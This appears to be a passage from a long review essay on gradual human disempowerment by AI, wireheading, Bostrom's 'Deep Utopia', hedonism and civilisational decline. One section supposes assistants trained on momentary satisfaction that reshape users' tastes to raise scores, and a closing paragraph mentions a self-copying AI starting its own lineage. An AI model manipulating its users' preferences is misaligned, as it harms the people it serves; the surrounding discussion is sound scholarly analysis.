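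In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) goes furthest by supposing that AI acts in everyone's best interests. He argues that once AI reliably makes better decisions, people who decide for themselves get worse results, so they stop deciding and lose the skill. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs. Krook assumes that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy, but someone who would gladly let a machine do their taxes and choose their dinner may disagree. His comparison also omits that people can switch off an AI assistant for as long as they still know how to live without it, whereas a person under a conservatorship cannot dismiss the guardian.

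### Institutions that no longer need people

People also have power because institutions need them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this need has done more than votes or consumer choice to keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with what people want. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over these systems as AI replaces human participation, and it can happen even if no AI seeks power.

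For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of demand. Firms make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers will lose to those that don't, and wages will disappear. People might still live well on investments or a basic income, but AI systems would make a growing share of economic decisions, and more of the economy would serve purposes that have nothing to do with people.

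Governments need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for its police and paperwork would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can neglect their citizens more easily. The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway, which was already a democracy when it discovered oil, has remained one.

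Culture has depended on people to spread its ideas and customs, and those that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems can now write songs, recommend them and discuss them. If they took over most of this activity, harmful ideas and customs could keep spreading even after ruining the people exposed to them. Kulveit and colleagues also fear that such a culture could produce superstimuli far stronger than today's social media.

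Institutions' dependence on human workers also gives them a selfish reason to oppose mass wireheading. In 1915 the British government cut pub opening hours, largely because it feared that drinking was slowing munitions production. A government whose weapons came from automated factories would lose that reason to care whether its citizens were sober, and might even prefer them to spend their evenings in a simulation rather than at a protest. Powerful AI could therefore remove this restraint on governments as well as the restraint that needing to work places on individuals.

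Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another often just moves the problem. If the state replaces lost wages with a basic income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they see and read. Companies that profit from AI can also spend money to change the law and public opinion.

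Comfort could make this loss of control harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity, "potentially masking" the shift in power. People who had lost their economic influence might have plenty to eat, better medical care and endless entertainment, so they would feel little urge to protest. In a worse scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become expensive. Engaging virtual worlds and pleasure-giving drugs might stay cheap, because developing them takes mostly thought, which AI would make abundant. People might then turn to manufactured pleasure because they could afford little else.

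Prosperity doesn't always make people passive. The students and workers who brought France to a standstill in 1968 had grown up during two decades of fast economic growth. But the ten million strikers were able to stop production because factories couldn't run without their labor.

Even a large loss of influence need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of getting it back, and that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to this. A society that spent thirty years on entertainment and could still take back control from its machines would have wasted a lot of time, but it would not be permanently disempowered. The philosopher Adam Bales's classification, summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI can dominate people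 by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Contented people could be thoroughly disenfranchised while still getting everything they wanted.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out politics. These stories describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", in which feedback always makes matters worse. In real societies, people organise against changes they dislike, and some resist changes simply because others are pushing them, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects major conflict over AI, perhaps even before the most powerful systems exist, and thinks that conflict could slow, reverse or redirect disempowerment.

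This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable. It is less convincing as a claim that nobody considered resistance, since Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the decline and coordinate against it. They answer that firms and countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Whether that is true depends on how large the advantage is and whether countries can agree to forgo it, and neither side can settle those questions by argument alone.

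People may also organise to defend the machines. Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that such scenarios neglect, and attachment can work against reactance. Users of GPT-4o protested until OpenAI brought it back. A government that tried to restrict AI companions could face similar protests from many more people, some of whom would feel that it was taking away their spouse.

### Drift that hides itself

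To resist, people must also recognise that something has gone wrong. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people notice when they can't find work or their votes stop mattering, but that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing". Culture shapes what people find valuable, so a change in culture also changes the standards they use to judge it. A generation that grew up with AI companions might see nothing missing from a life without close human friends, and so have no reason to complain.

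The mechanism is plausible, and it is the three-year example on the scale of a whole society. But the contrast with the economy is too sharp, since Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity could hide economic disempowerment too. The argument also risks becoming impossible to refute if complaints count as evidence that people are losing their culture and a lack of complaints counts as evidence that they have already lost it. Many changes in what people value, such as the growing belief that women should be free to choose a career, are improvements even though they look strange by older standards.

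A culture rarely changes all its standards at once, so people have some ways to check the ones that do change. They can listen to those who remember an earlier time or live somewhere that changed less, and they can try living without the new thing. Many participants in the Facebook experiment, for example, put a lower price on the service after living without it. This test would be harder for someone who had had an AI companion for twenty years, or in a society where nobody remembered living any other way.

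Sahoo also proposes measures that do not depend on whether people feel a loss, including the share of widely consumed works that humans make, the share of distribution decisions that humans make, and how much people interact with one another compared with AI. These would be useful, but a low score would not prove harm, since people might choose a machine-made song because it is better. A companion paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years without countermeasures. That figure comes from Sahoo's own simulation, not from observations of real societies.

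### Could better assistants prevent it?

One reply is that a well-aligned assistant would warn its user. Before the woman began her year of entertainment, it could tell her that people like her usually lose interest in their projects and ask whether she wanted that. She would still have her original preferences, so she would be well placed to act on the warning. It could work much better than a general health notice because the assistant would know about her book.

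But this reply assumes that the assistant counts the change as a harm, and training might not produce such an assistant. If the company rewards satisfaction at the time, a warning that annoys the user lowers the score, while successfully changing the user's tastes raises it. The harm may also be hard to find by checking answers one at a time, because in Oberman's model a message can increase someone's reliance even when it recommends what they would have done anyway. And warning one person does little against gradual disempowerment, because the state's need for its citizens' taxes would not grow if she alone went back to work.

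People could instead ask for an assistant that protects their long-term aims. Alice uses hers as a commitment device when she tells it to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Such an assistant might keep refusing where human helpers give in, as the family of the woman with the thalamic electrode did when they kept giving her stimulator back. The danger is lock-in, because an assistant that always refuses would override Alice's choices even if she recovered her health or decided that she preferred a shorter life with hamburgers.

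A delay would deal with much of this. Alice's assistant could refuse today's order but let her ask at any time to change the rule, with the change taking effect two weeks later unless she withdrew the request. A considered change of mind would last through the wait, but a passing craving rarely would. The phone users who set their own daily limits benefited from a weaker version, with a wait of only a day. A delay would help less with a slow shift in taste, because someone who has wanted something different for a year will still want it in two weeks. For that, Alice would need a yearly review that reminded her of what she had hoped for at the start and left the decision to her.

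Such tools help only those who ask for them. Many of the people most at risk won't ask because they won't foresee the problem, and others will ask only after their aims have changed. A company could turn the protection on by default and let users opt out, as some employers do with pensions. It would then have to decide which aims to protect for people who have never stated any, which again raises the problem of choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences.

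The most optimistic reply is that competition will favour protective assistants. Customers might pay more for an assistant that helped them finish a book than for one that wasted their evenings, and recommend it to their friends. This reply has some support. A company that wants viewers next year has a reason not to disappoint them with clickbait today, and users of the companion apps were more inclined to leave when they noticed manipulation.

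Customers in these examples end up dissatisfied, whereas the customer in the three-year example ends up delighted. By the second year she rates the entertainment 9 and may no longer want to write the book, even if a rival offers to help. Competition rewards companies for satisfying the preferences customers have when they choose, including preferences the product has changed. Competition should therefore work best for people who compare assistants while they still care about their projects, and for buyers, such as parents or employers, who don't use the product themselves.

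But competition at work may push people to hand over more of their judgement to AI. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such a team can win by working faster, even if its human members have handed over so much judgement that the results no longer reflect their values. A lawyer who thinks through every case might serve her clients' deeper interests and still lose those clients to a firm that answers in a minute.

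Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates, which would argue for their interests where humans are too slow to keep up. A delegate could read a thousand pages of draft law overnight and object to a clause that hurts its client. This would restore some influence to people who had lost it because they lacked speed or expertise. But a delegate has to learn what its client wants, and if the client has come to want only entertainment, a faithful delegate would ask the government for more entertainment.

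## Bostrom's solved world: would a life of engineered pleasure be bad?

An AI delegate that asked the government for more entertainment would fail its client only if something else would be better for that client. Claim 5, that a drift into pleasure would be a grave and lasting loss, depends partly on the same judgement about what is better for people. The fairest way to test that judgement is to imagine a world where nothing else has gone wrong. Everyone is free and well fed, the pleasure does no damage, and people can have as much of it as they like.

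Nick Bostrom became famous for warning that superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, but in *Deep Utopia* (2024) he supposes that people have built it safely and used it well. In this solved world, no practical purpose requires human effort. Human nature is also "fully malleable", so people can change their moods, tastes and abilities at will. The Independent reports that he calls this a "plastic utopia". He describes this future without advocating it. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, notes that Bostrom compares the exercise to a particle accelerator, because extreme conditions can reveal what human values consist of.

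### Losing work and losing every practical reason

Hammerton explains that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which machines do all the paid work, from "deep redundancy", in which machines do everything else better too. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure would let people cope well without jobs. *Book review*, a reader's review on GreaterWrong, reports his point that children and retired people don't work either, and nobody regards them as failures.

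But a retired woman still has practical reasons to do things. She swims to stay healthy, studies Italian to speak it on holiday, and cooks because she would otherwise go hungry. Deep redundancy would remove these reasons too. Tiny robots could condition her muscles while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Italian.

Bostrom even suggests that loving parents might leave child-rearing to robots that never lose their patience. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is right. Much of the care that people give one another meets small needs, and what they gain from helping may outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better.

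In *The path to utopia*, a 2024 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which gives its soft body a shape. He asks whether people without such needs would become contented "pleasure blobs". Studies of people who don't need a job, such as lottery winners, can't answer this because those people still have other practical needs, like brushing their teeth.

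### Pleasure and what could be added to it

Bostrom answers by starting with pleasure and adding other goods one at a time. He thinks raw pleasure "might ultimately be the most important single thing" in utopia, although he finds it intellectually uninteresting. Safe technology would make pleasure reliable and harmless to health, unlike that of the addict on a dirty mattress whom people tend to picture. He also suspects that many critics would change their minds if they tried such pleasure. In his *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a possible future self writes to a present-day human, hoping the human will choose the same life.

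Scott Alexander's review of *Deep Utopia* imagines safe and varied wireheading. A person could walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a new parent and the excitement of Einstein discovering relativity, then enjoy a different mixture that afternoon. If this seemed meaningless, technology could supply the feeling of meaning too, as some drugs already do for a few hours. Alexander therefore treats such bliss as the worst case in utopia, a fallback for anyone who can find nothing better to do.

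Even if critics changed their minds, as Bostrom predicts, they might still be wrong. A person who has just had the most intense pleasure of their life may be in no state to judge it, and people have said similar things about heroin. But someone who has never felt it isn't an ideal judge either, just as someone who had never heard music couldn't say whether it was worth the price of a piano.

Next Bostrom adds rich experience, meaning pleasure that people take in something, such as beauty or an elegant scientific theory. In some traditional ideas of heaven, for example, the blessed feel love and happiness from contemplating God. People in a plastic utopia could also improve their ability to appreciate things, so that they noticed more in a Shakespeare play than any scholar does today.

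He then adds activities that are absorbing for their own sake. Daniel S. Smith, in a blog post for *The Times of Israel*, mentions building sandcastles, bird-watching and witty conversation. Someone who likes building sandcastles can still enjoy it even if an AI could build a better one.

Some people want a goal as well, and Bostrom thinks they could invent one. Golfers have no need to get a ball into eighteen holes and could do it much faster by hand, but they adopt a goal that includes using a golf club. In utopia, people could similarly decide to climb a mountain without help from robots. The philosopher Bernard Suits called such activities games, but Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects" because some are serious undertakings, such as the race to the South Pole.

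Finally, Bostrom looks for purposes that people don't invent for themselves. Suppose Ana wants her friend Ben to be happy, and Ben wants her to play the violin at his birthday. A robot might play better, but it couldn't give Ben what he wants, so Ana has a real reason to practise. Arena Magazine says Bostrom calls this the "gift of purpose". Traditions can give people similar reasons, because a family that sent robots to perform its religious rituals wouldn't really be keeping up the tradition.

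Alexander finds some versions of this gimmicky, such as a person who promises to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The ordinary versions are more convincing. For example, a bride might be disappointed to learn that her sister had asked an AI to write the wedding speech, however good it was. Bostrom expects people to notice more of these "quiet" values once they have no urgent problems, much as stars become visible after sunset.

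These purposes could be fragile in a world where people can edit their own desires. Ana has a reason to practise only as long as Ben keeps his wish, and he could alter himself to enjoy a robot's playing just as much. If Ana found practising a burden, doing so might even seem considerate. Such purposes would last only if people valued their attachments enough not to edit them.

### Sport, religion and the right to fall off a mountain

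Alexander doubts that sport would survive in such a world. He imagines that scientists understand weightlifting so completely that a computer can predict from a person's genes exactly how much they will lift after two years of perfect training. The winner would then be whichever of a few gifted people missed the fewest sessions. If people had robot bodies, the richest might win. Organisers could ban such advantages, but they would struggle to define what was unfair when people could choose every part of their bodies.

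This objection is stronger against watching sport than against taking part in it. Tens of thousands of people run the London Marathon every year with no hope of winning, and chess has remained popular since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Organisers with perfect forecasts could also match opponents so evenly that nobody knew who would win, although luck would then decide many results.

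Religion may be harder to preserve. Alexander thinks worship might become as routine as filing a tax return if superintelligent people could find out which religion was true. He also asks how people could pray if they lacked nothing, or repent if they could delete the wish to sin. But many religious people pray to give thanks, and they might have more to be thankful for.

Alexander's favourite idea in the book, which Bostrom barely develops, is that utopians could set aside zones where the technology is switched off, so a climber who fell into a crevasse on Everest would really die. Alexander asks what should happen if she changes her mind and screams for help. Rescuing her would mean the danger was never real, but leaving her there would let her die against her present wishes because of a decision she made earlier. He suggests climbers might agree on a safe word beforehand and wonders whether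 the law should let them go without one.

The zones could be much larger than a mountain. Alexander imagines farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails, or a simulation in which someone lives as Napoleon with no memory of utopia. The simulation is an experience machine that people would enter to find hardship. It might satisfy people who want drama but not those who want to achieve something real.

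He also complains that Bostrom wrote no story set in a deep utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one himself that made the characters' lives look happy and meaningful. The GreaterWrong reviewer thinks many critics offer a "proof by failure of imagination". That seems a fair warning about Alexander's test, because a medieval peasant who dreamed of endless food and rest could hardly have written a convincing story about a retired accountant who restores motorcycles.

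### Can new goods make up for lost ones?

Bostrom argues that even if life in utopia had less meaning, its other goods might make up for this. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh the goods against one another. Without that, nobody can tell whether a great deal of beauty compensates for having nothing useful to do.

The dispute is partly about what makes a life meaningful. As Hammerton describes the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life requires being oriented towards the good in a way that produces something of value. People whose efforts were entirely redundant could not do this. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good things around them. Hammerton finds this view plausible but points out that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals.

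Lederman's essay concedes more to the pessimists than Bostrom does but still rejects their conclusion. He thinks that work which meets other people's needs is good in itself, so a world without it would lose something of value. He compares this loss to the decline of the dialects in Val Camonica, an Italian valley where few young people still speak them. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. The old people grieve for the dialects, but they don't want to return to a time when they weren't sure of a meal. Lederman expects that love, friendship and new works of art would more than make up for the loss of needed work.

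Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, disagrees with this kind of reassurance. He argues that people's identities and projects have a history, so they can't simply exchange one source of meaning for another. If a translator who has spent thirty years on Russian poetry loses her work to AI and takes up pottery, it could be just as worthwhile in general and still mean much less to her. Agatonović (2025) similarly stresses that people have traditionally realised themselves through work.

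Scripter's argument is strongest for the people he is writing about, who lose their jobs while many others keep theirs. The translator's granddaughter, who never expected to have a career, would not lose one. Lederman also thinks the next generation would adapt, though he fears he might not. Neither argument shows that a solved world would be worse for people who grew up in it, but both are reasons to reach it slowly.

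### The case for engineered happiness

The strongest reason to welcome engineered pleasure comes from hedonism about well-being, the theory that Robert Nozick meant his experience machine to refute. Almost everyone accepts that pleasure is good for the person who feels it, and hedonists add that other supposed goods seem much less valuable without it. It is hard to envy a friendship that neither friend enjoys, or a lifetime of knowledge that bores the person who has it.

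Hedonists also have an explanation for why people value achievement for its own sake. The philosopher Roger Crisp suggested in 2006 that this attitude may have helped people survive, since those who cared about catching a deer did better than those who cared only about feeling successful. The attitude would be useful whether or not achievement had any value apart from enjoyment. But evolution also shaped people's love of pleasure, so the same argument could count against hedonism. Hedonists reply that people know pleasure is good simply by feeling it.

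David Pearce, a British philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that humans should use biotechnology to abolish suffering and make everyone far happier. He proposes "gradients of bliss" rather than uniform bliss. People's moods would still rise and fall with events but would never become unpleasant.

Suppose a woman's mood now ranges from −10 to +10, and genetic engineering raises the whole range by 80 points. A visit from her son, which used to feel like +8, would feel like +88, and a quarrel that felt like −6 would feel like +74. She would still prefer the visit by 14 points. Adding the same amount to the value of every option leaves their order unchanged, so she could go on learning from experience and looking after her relationships.

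This arithmetic assumes that the brain responds only to differences, but a person at +74 might be slower to end a quarrel than a person at −6. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whom researchers described in 2019, has a rare mutation that leaves her with almost no pain or anxiety, yet she raised a family and worked as a teacher. Her life is a little evidence that great contentment need not make someone passive, though one case can't show how a whole society would behave. She has also burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own skin. Bostrom's book suggests a remedy, an invisible layer of sensors that would jerk a person's hand away from a hot plate without causing pain.

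*Wireheading Done Right* (2016), an essay by the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson, proposes a more radical design. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, such as excitement; slow, such as deep relaxation; and spiritual, which comes with a changed view of the world. Drugs that produce only one kind tend to trap people. Someone on methamphetamine, for example, may repeat a single pleasant task for tens of hours.

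His solution is to rewire the brain so that feeling one kind of euphoria temporarily dulls a person's response to it and makes the next kind easier to feel. Two imaginary wireheads, Leona and Link, work energetically in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax completely at night. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay as they are, and they keep learning.

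The design depends on the chance of moving from one mood to another. If someone who feels excited has a 1 in 8 chance each hour of leaving that mood, the excitement lasts eight hours on average. If a drug cuts the chance to 1 in 100, the excitement lasts about four days. Gómez Emilsson had studied such transitions in the mood reports of hundreds of thousands of social network users, who picked from 176 words for emotions. That work describes how moods follow one another, but nobody yet knows how to change those transitions safely.

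A daily cycle also has a drawback that Pearce's gradients avoid. Leona's timetable might make her ecstatic on the afternoon of a friend's funeral, when most people would rather be sad. Letting her mood respond to events instead would bring her closer to Pearce's proposal.

### The case for more than pleasure

The best-known portrait of people who settle for comfort is Friedrich Nietzsche's "last man". In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra describes the last man to a crowd, hoping to disgust them. The last men say they have invented happiness. They work a little because it entertains them, avoid anything strenuous, and take small doses of poison for pleasant dreams. Instead of being disgusted, the crowd begs Zarathustra to turn them into last men.

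Nietzsche complains that such people have stopped trying to become anything greater. His complaint applies better to someone who spends every evening on mild amusement than to Bostrom's utopians, who might feel far more than Nietzsche ever did. The crowd also had good reason to want an easier life, since many people in 1883 worked long days and buried several of their children. Lederman is drawn to this kind of pessimism but calls it "misplaced machismo". He thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left nobody to rescue.

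Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection is that he wants to discover things, and engineered pleasure would give him only the feeling of discovery. This objection doesn't depend on admiring struggle. In a 2007 essay, he recalled a futurist who predicted that pills would one day supply the joy of scientific discovery and be much more fun than science. Yudkowsky agreed such pills were probably possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take them.

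In later essays he argued that human values are many and that losing even one could ruin the future. His main example is boredom. Suppose a powerful AI shared every human value except the wish for novelty. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever, and nobody would mind. A hedonist can answer that if nobody minds, nothing is wrong. Bostrom's distinction between boredom and boringness clarifies the disagreement. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man named Peer alters his mind so that he delights in carving table legs, and he carves them by the hundred thousand. Peer is never bored, but his life is boring, and the disagreement is over whether that is bad for him.

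Yudkowsky's essays on fun also explain why he wouldn't want machines to do everything. If the point of a computer game were to win, the perfect game would show a victory screen as soon as the player switched it on. People value the whole process of playing, including the difficulty. He would therefore like technology to remove tedious work and leave people with better work, and they could still be much happier than they are now.

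Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, uses neuroscience to argue that people want more than pleasure. He begins with a variant of Nozick's experience machine in which scientists would launch the machine into deep space, and most people refuse it. Since people can be wrong about their own desires, he then turns to Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. In one experiment, rats deprived of salt for the first time wanted an intensely salty solution as soon as they encountered it. They had never enjoyed one before, so their desire could not have come from remembered pleasure.

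This is good evidence against the theory that animals pursue only pleasure, but much weaker evidence against hedonism about well-being, which concerns what is good for people. The woman who could not leave her thalamic stimulator alone wanted it desperately, but wanting it did not make it good for her. One reader replied to Muehlhauser that a better machine could stimulate wanting as well as liking. To answer this, Muehlhauser would need to show that the things people want have value beyond the satisfaction of wanting them, and brain recordings can't show that.

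Objective-list theories hold that several things, usually including knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they produce pleasure. On such a theory, a blissful person who knows nothing and loves nobody lacks things that would be good for them, even if they don't feel the lack. Pleasure is usually on the list too, so these theories can count engineered happiness as a real gain.

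One of Crisp's thought experiments shows the appeal of a longer list. An angel offers an unborn soul the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, which feels only the mildest pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If Haydn has 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, his total is 7,700. An oyster with a hundredth of a unit a year would overtake him after 770,000 years. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure has to recommend the oyster. Some follow John Stuart Mill and say that Haydn's pleasures are of a higher quality, though critics suspect that this counts other values as pleasure.

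The weakness of objective lists is that they depend on the values of whoever writes them. The GreaterWrong reviewer thinks Bostrom pays too much attention to the values of the people who now debate utopia, and notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. For example, a Buddhist monk who has spent decades learning to want less might not agree that he needs more achievements.

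### Choosing without knowing who is right

Hedonists and their critics can both reject the kinds of wireheading that now seem most likely. Gómez Emilsson calls the unguarded pursuit of a single euphoria a road to oblivion, and Yudkowsky would object to its narrowness too. A compulsion that brings little enjoyment is bad under both hedonism and rival theories. Hedonists also have a reason to avoid an irreversible state, because people who could never leave would miss any better pleasure discovered later. The two sides would still disagree about bliss that is safe, permanent and known to be the best possible, which a strict hedonist would accept and Yudkowsky would reject.

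People who aren't sure which theory is true still have to act. One common proposal is to weigh each theory's verdict by the probability that it is right. Suppose that a society must choose between uniform bliss and a very happy life that also contains friends and projects. Hedonism gives bliss 100 points and the mixed life 80, since projects bring some frustration. An objective-list theory gives them 10 and 90. If *p* is the probability that hedonism is true, bliss has the higher expected value only when

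100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) > 80*p* + 90(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.8. A society would have to be more than 80 percent sure of hedonism before it chose uniform bliss.

The result depends on whether the two theories' scores are on the same scale. A hedonist might say that the pleasures at stake are so great that the scores should be 1,000 and 800. Bliss would then score higher whenever *p* was above about 0.29. Philosophers disagree about how to compare scores across theories, and about whether it can be done at all, so this method can't settle the choice by itself.

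A stronger argument is that a civilisation would lose very little by waiting. If it could last for a million years, a century spent deciding would be 0.01 percent of that time. It could still choose permanent bliss afterwards, but people who had already entered that state could not change their minds. This reasoning works less well for individuals. A man of 75 in constant pain may die before the decision is made, so keeping options open for humanity is no reason to deny him relief.

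Keeping options open also means keeping the skills and curiosity people would need to use them. Bostrom hopes that whoever decides will decide with open-minded curiosity and generosity. He warns against letting the answer depend on something as arbitrary as a person's current neurotransmitter levels.

Bias would be hard to avoid in choosing between states of mind, since blissful people and ordinary ones would each judge by how they already felt. One fairer test would be to let volunteers live each way for several years and ask them to choose at the end of each period. If nearly all of them gave the same answer both times, it would deserve a lot of weight. If they chose bliss while blissful and ordinary life while living it, their answers would not settle the question, and society would have good reason to keep both ways of life available.

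## Could a whole civilisation stop? Decline, the silent sky and selection

If a society lets people choose between engineered bliss and ordinary life, the two groups may not both exist three centuries later. If nearly everyone chooses bliss and stops working and having children, the society may shrink until it falls apart. But the few who refuse might raise large families, and their descendants could eventually replace everyone else. The outcome matters for claim 4, that nothing will stop the drift into pleasure, and for the part of claim 5 about the loss being lasting.

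### From addiction to collapse

In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) warned that technology could make direct reward so easy to get that it damages civilisation as a whole. They wrote that academics had barely mentioned this danger and that new ways to stimulate the brain could multiply within 10 to 30 years.

When they wrote, electrodes deep in the brain cost $30,000 to $50,000 and required major surgery, so hardly anyone would have wanted them for fun. They expected easier methods to follow. In 2015 researchers engineered yeast to make hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. The yeast produced far too little to be useful, but a better strain could let people brew opioids at home and would look like ordinary yeast to the police. Sets of electromagnetic coils, aimed with the help of AI, might reach the brain's reward centres from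 outside the skull. Later, people might steer microscopic implants through their own brains, a little closer to those centres each time. AI could also find ways to increase reward without touching the brain, for example by adjusting a game's plot and sounds to suit each player.

Turchin and Denkenberger worry most about methods that people can spread through knowledge alone. In the "choking game", teenagers briefly strangle themselves to feel high, which requires no supply that police could seize. The game killed at least 82 people in the United States between 1995 and 2007.

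Past addictions never threatened civilisation as a whole, because they either spread slowly enough for society to respond or affected only a small part of the population. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore list what a catastrophic "super-drug" would need. It would be easy to get and use, and would lead people to take ever stronger doses. Its users would have a reason to recruit others, and perhaps a philosophy to justify what they were doing. It would look harmless until it had spread too widely for the authorities to control.

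Tobacco nearly fit this description in the first half of the twentieth century. It was cheap, addictive and sociable, and most people did not know how dangerous it was. It shortens smokers' lives by about ten years on average. Yet civilisation carried on, because smokers still went to work and raised children. A catastrophic product would also have to stop people from working or raising children.

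Turchin and Denkenberger describe many ways direct reward could kill people, including overdose, neglect of their health and botched implants. They cite a 1976 experiment in which rhesus monkeys had almost unlimited access to stimulant drugs. Most of those given cocaine or amphetamines died within five days, but three of the five given diethylpropion, an appetite suppressant, survived the experiment, which lasted about a month. One animal ate less at first but was eating its usual amount again by day 13, while still taking the drug. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that death by starvation is not inevitable, but that the dangers together could become a global threat. This inference is weak, because the number of ways an addict can die is little evidence of how many people will become addicts.

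Falling birth rates could do more damage than deaths. Some drugs reduce people's interest in sex, and sex robots might satisfy desires that would otherwise lead to a family. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a pet can satisfy part of the wish for a child, though many families have both children and pets.

They also expect mass unemployment and a basic income to supply the pleasure industry with customers, because people with nothing to do would turn to cheap stimulation, including newly legal drugs. They offer no data for this, and the temporary payments in OpenResearch's trial reduced work only slightly.

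Still, Turchin and Denkenberger think it very unlikely that wireheading alone would cause human extinction, because it is hard to imagine everyone doing the same thing at once. The variety of artificial pleasures also gives some protection, since a person who moves between many of them lives somewhat as people do now. They worry that wireheading could contribute to a social collapse, which might later lead to extinction.

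A commenter on Turchin's copy of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum called the idea of such a disaster "pretty absurd", arguing that people would avoid a device they knew to be dangerous and that better control over stimulation would also make it safer. Equipment could switch off a current at the first sign of trouble, which is impossible with a drug already in the blood. This is a good reply to the fear of mass deaths, but it doesn't answer the fear of falling births, because people could live long and healthy lives with a safe device and still have no children.

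### Why is the sky silent?

If technology regularly led intelligent species into wireheading, that might explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and a species that kept multiplying could colonise it in a few million years. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was.

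During the Cold War, some people suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations blow themselves up. Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, proposed instead that aliens "just get addicted to computer games". Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argues that technology is better at faking the signals of survival and reproduction than at providing the real thing. For example, filming *Star Wars* is much easier than colonising the galaxy. He calls this the "Great Temptation", and suspects that most intelligent species die out gradually as they devote more time and resources to their pleasures and less to their children.

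Miller's evidence that humans are doing the same was that firms like Sony and Samsung, not Boeing, received the most patents in 2005. But electronics companies also make parts for hospitals and spacecraft, and several times as many rockets now reach orbit each year as in 2005. People have evidently been able to play more computer games while also exploring space.

The main difficulty with Miller's explanation is that it has to hold for almost every civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, makes this point about all such explanations. If 1,000 civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99 percent of them had settled for simulated pleasures, ten would be left, and even one could fill the galaxy with its probes. Each civilisation would need about a 99.93 percent chance of settling for there to be an even chance that all 1,000 did.

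Every group within each civilisation would have to give in too. If a civilisation had 100 groups, each with an independent 99 percent chance of giving in, the chance that all of them did would be only 37 percent. Real groups copy one another and use the same technology, so a product that captured one would probably capture many others. That makes Miller's explanation somewhat less far-fetched, but it would still have to hold for minds that evolved separately on hundreds of planets.

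Even a civilisation devoted to pleasure might not be silent. Its simulations would need energy, and stars eventually burn out, so it would have a reason to send machines to collect fuel elsewhere.

There may be no other civilisations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox seems puzzling because people multiply single best guesses for very uncertain quantities, such as how often life begins. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the galaxy contains 1,000 civilisations and a 90 percent chance that it contains only ours. The average is about 100, but we are probably alone. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) also favours the view that aliens do not exist, perhaps because intelligence evolves only after several unlikely steps. If so, the silent sky is not evidence about what happens to civilisations after they invent absorbing entertainment such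 as computer games.

### The people who refuse

Miller also gave a reason to doubt that the Great Temptation would wipe out a whole species. People differ in self-control partly because of their genes. Those who resist will have more children, so later generations should be better at resisting. He expected religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism to outlast everyone else, and any aliens they met to have survived the same temptation.

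In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel extends this argument to Bostrom's solved world. Natural selection requires only that some individuals reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that let them do so. Most technological utopias would probably meet both conditions. The first AI system that could copy itself and keep its design stable across copies would start its own evolutionary lineage. Even beings with no interest in reproducing would then have to compete with its descendants for space and energy.

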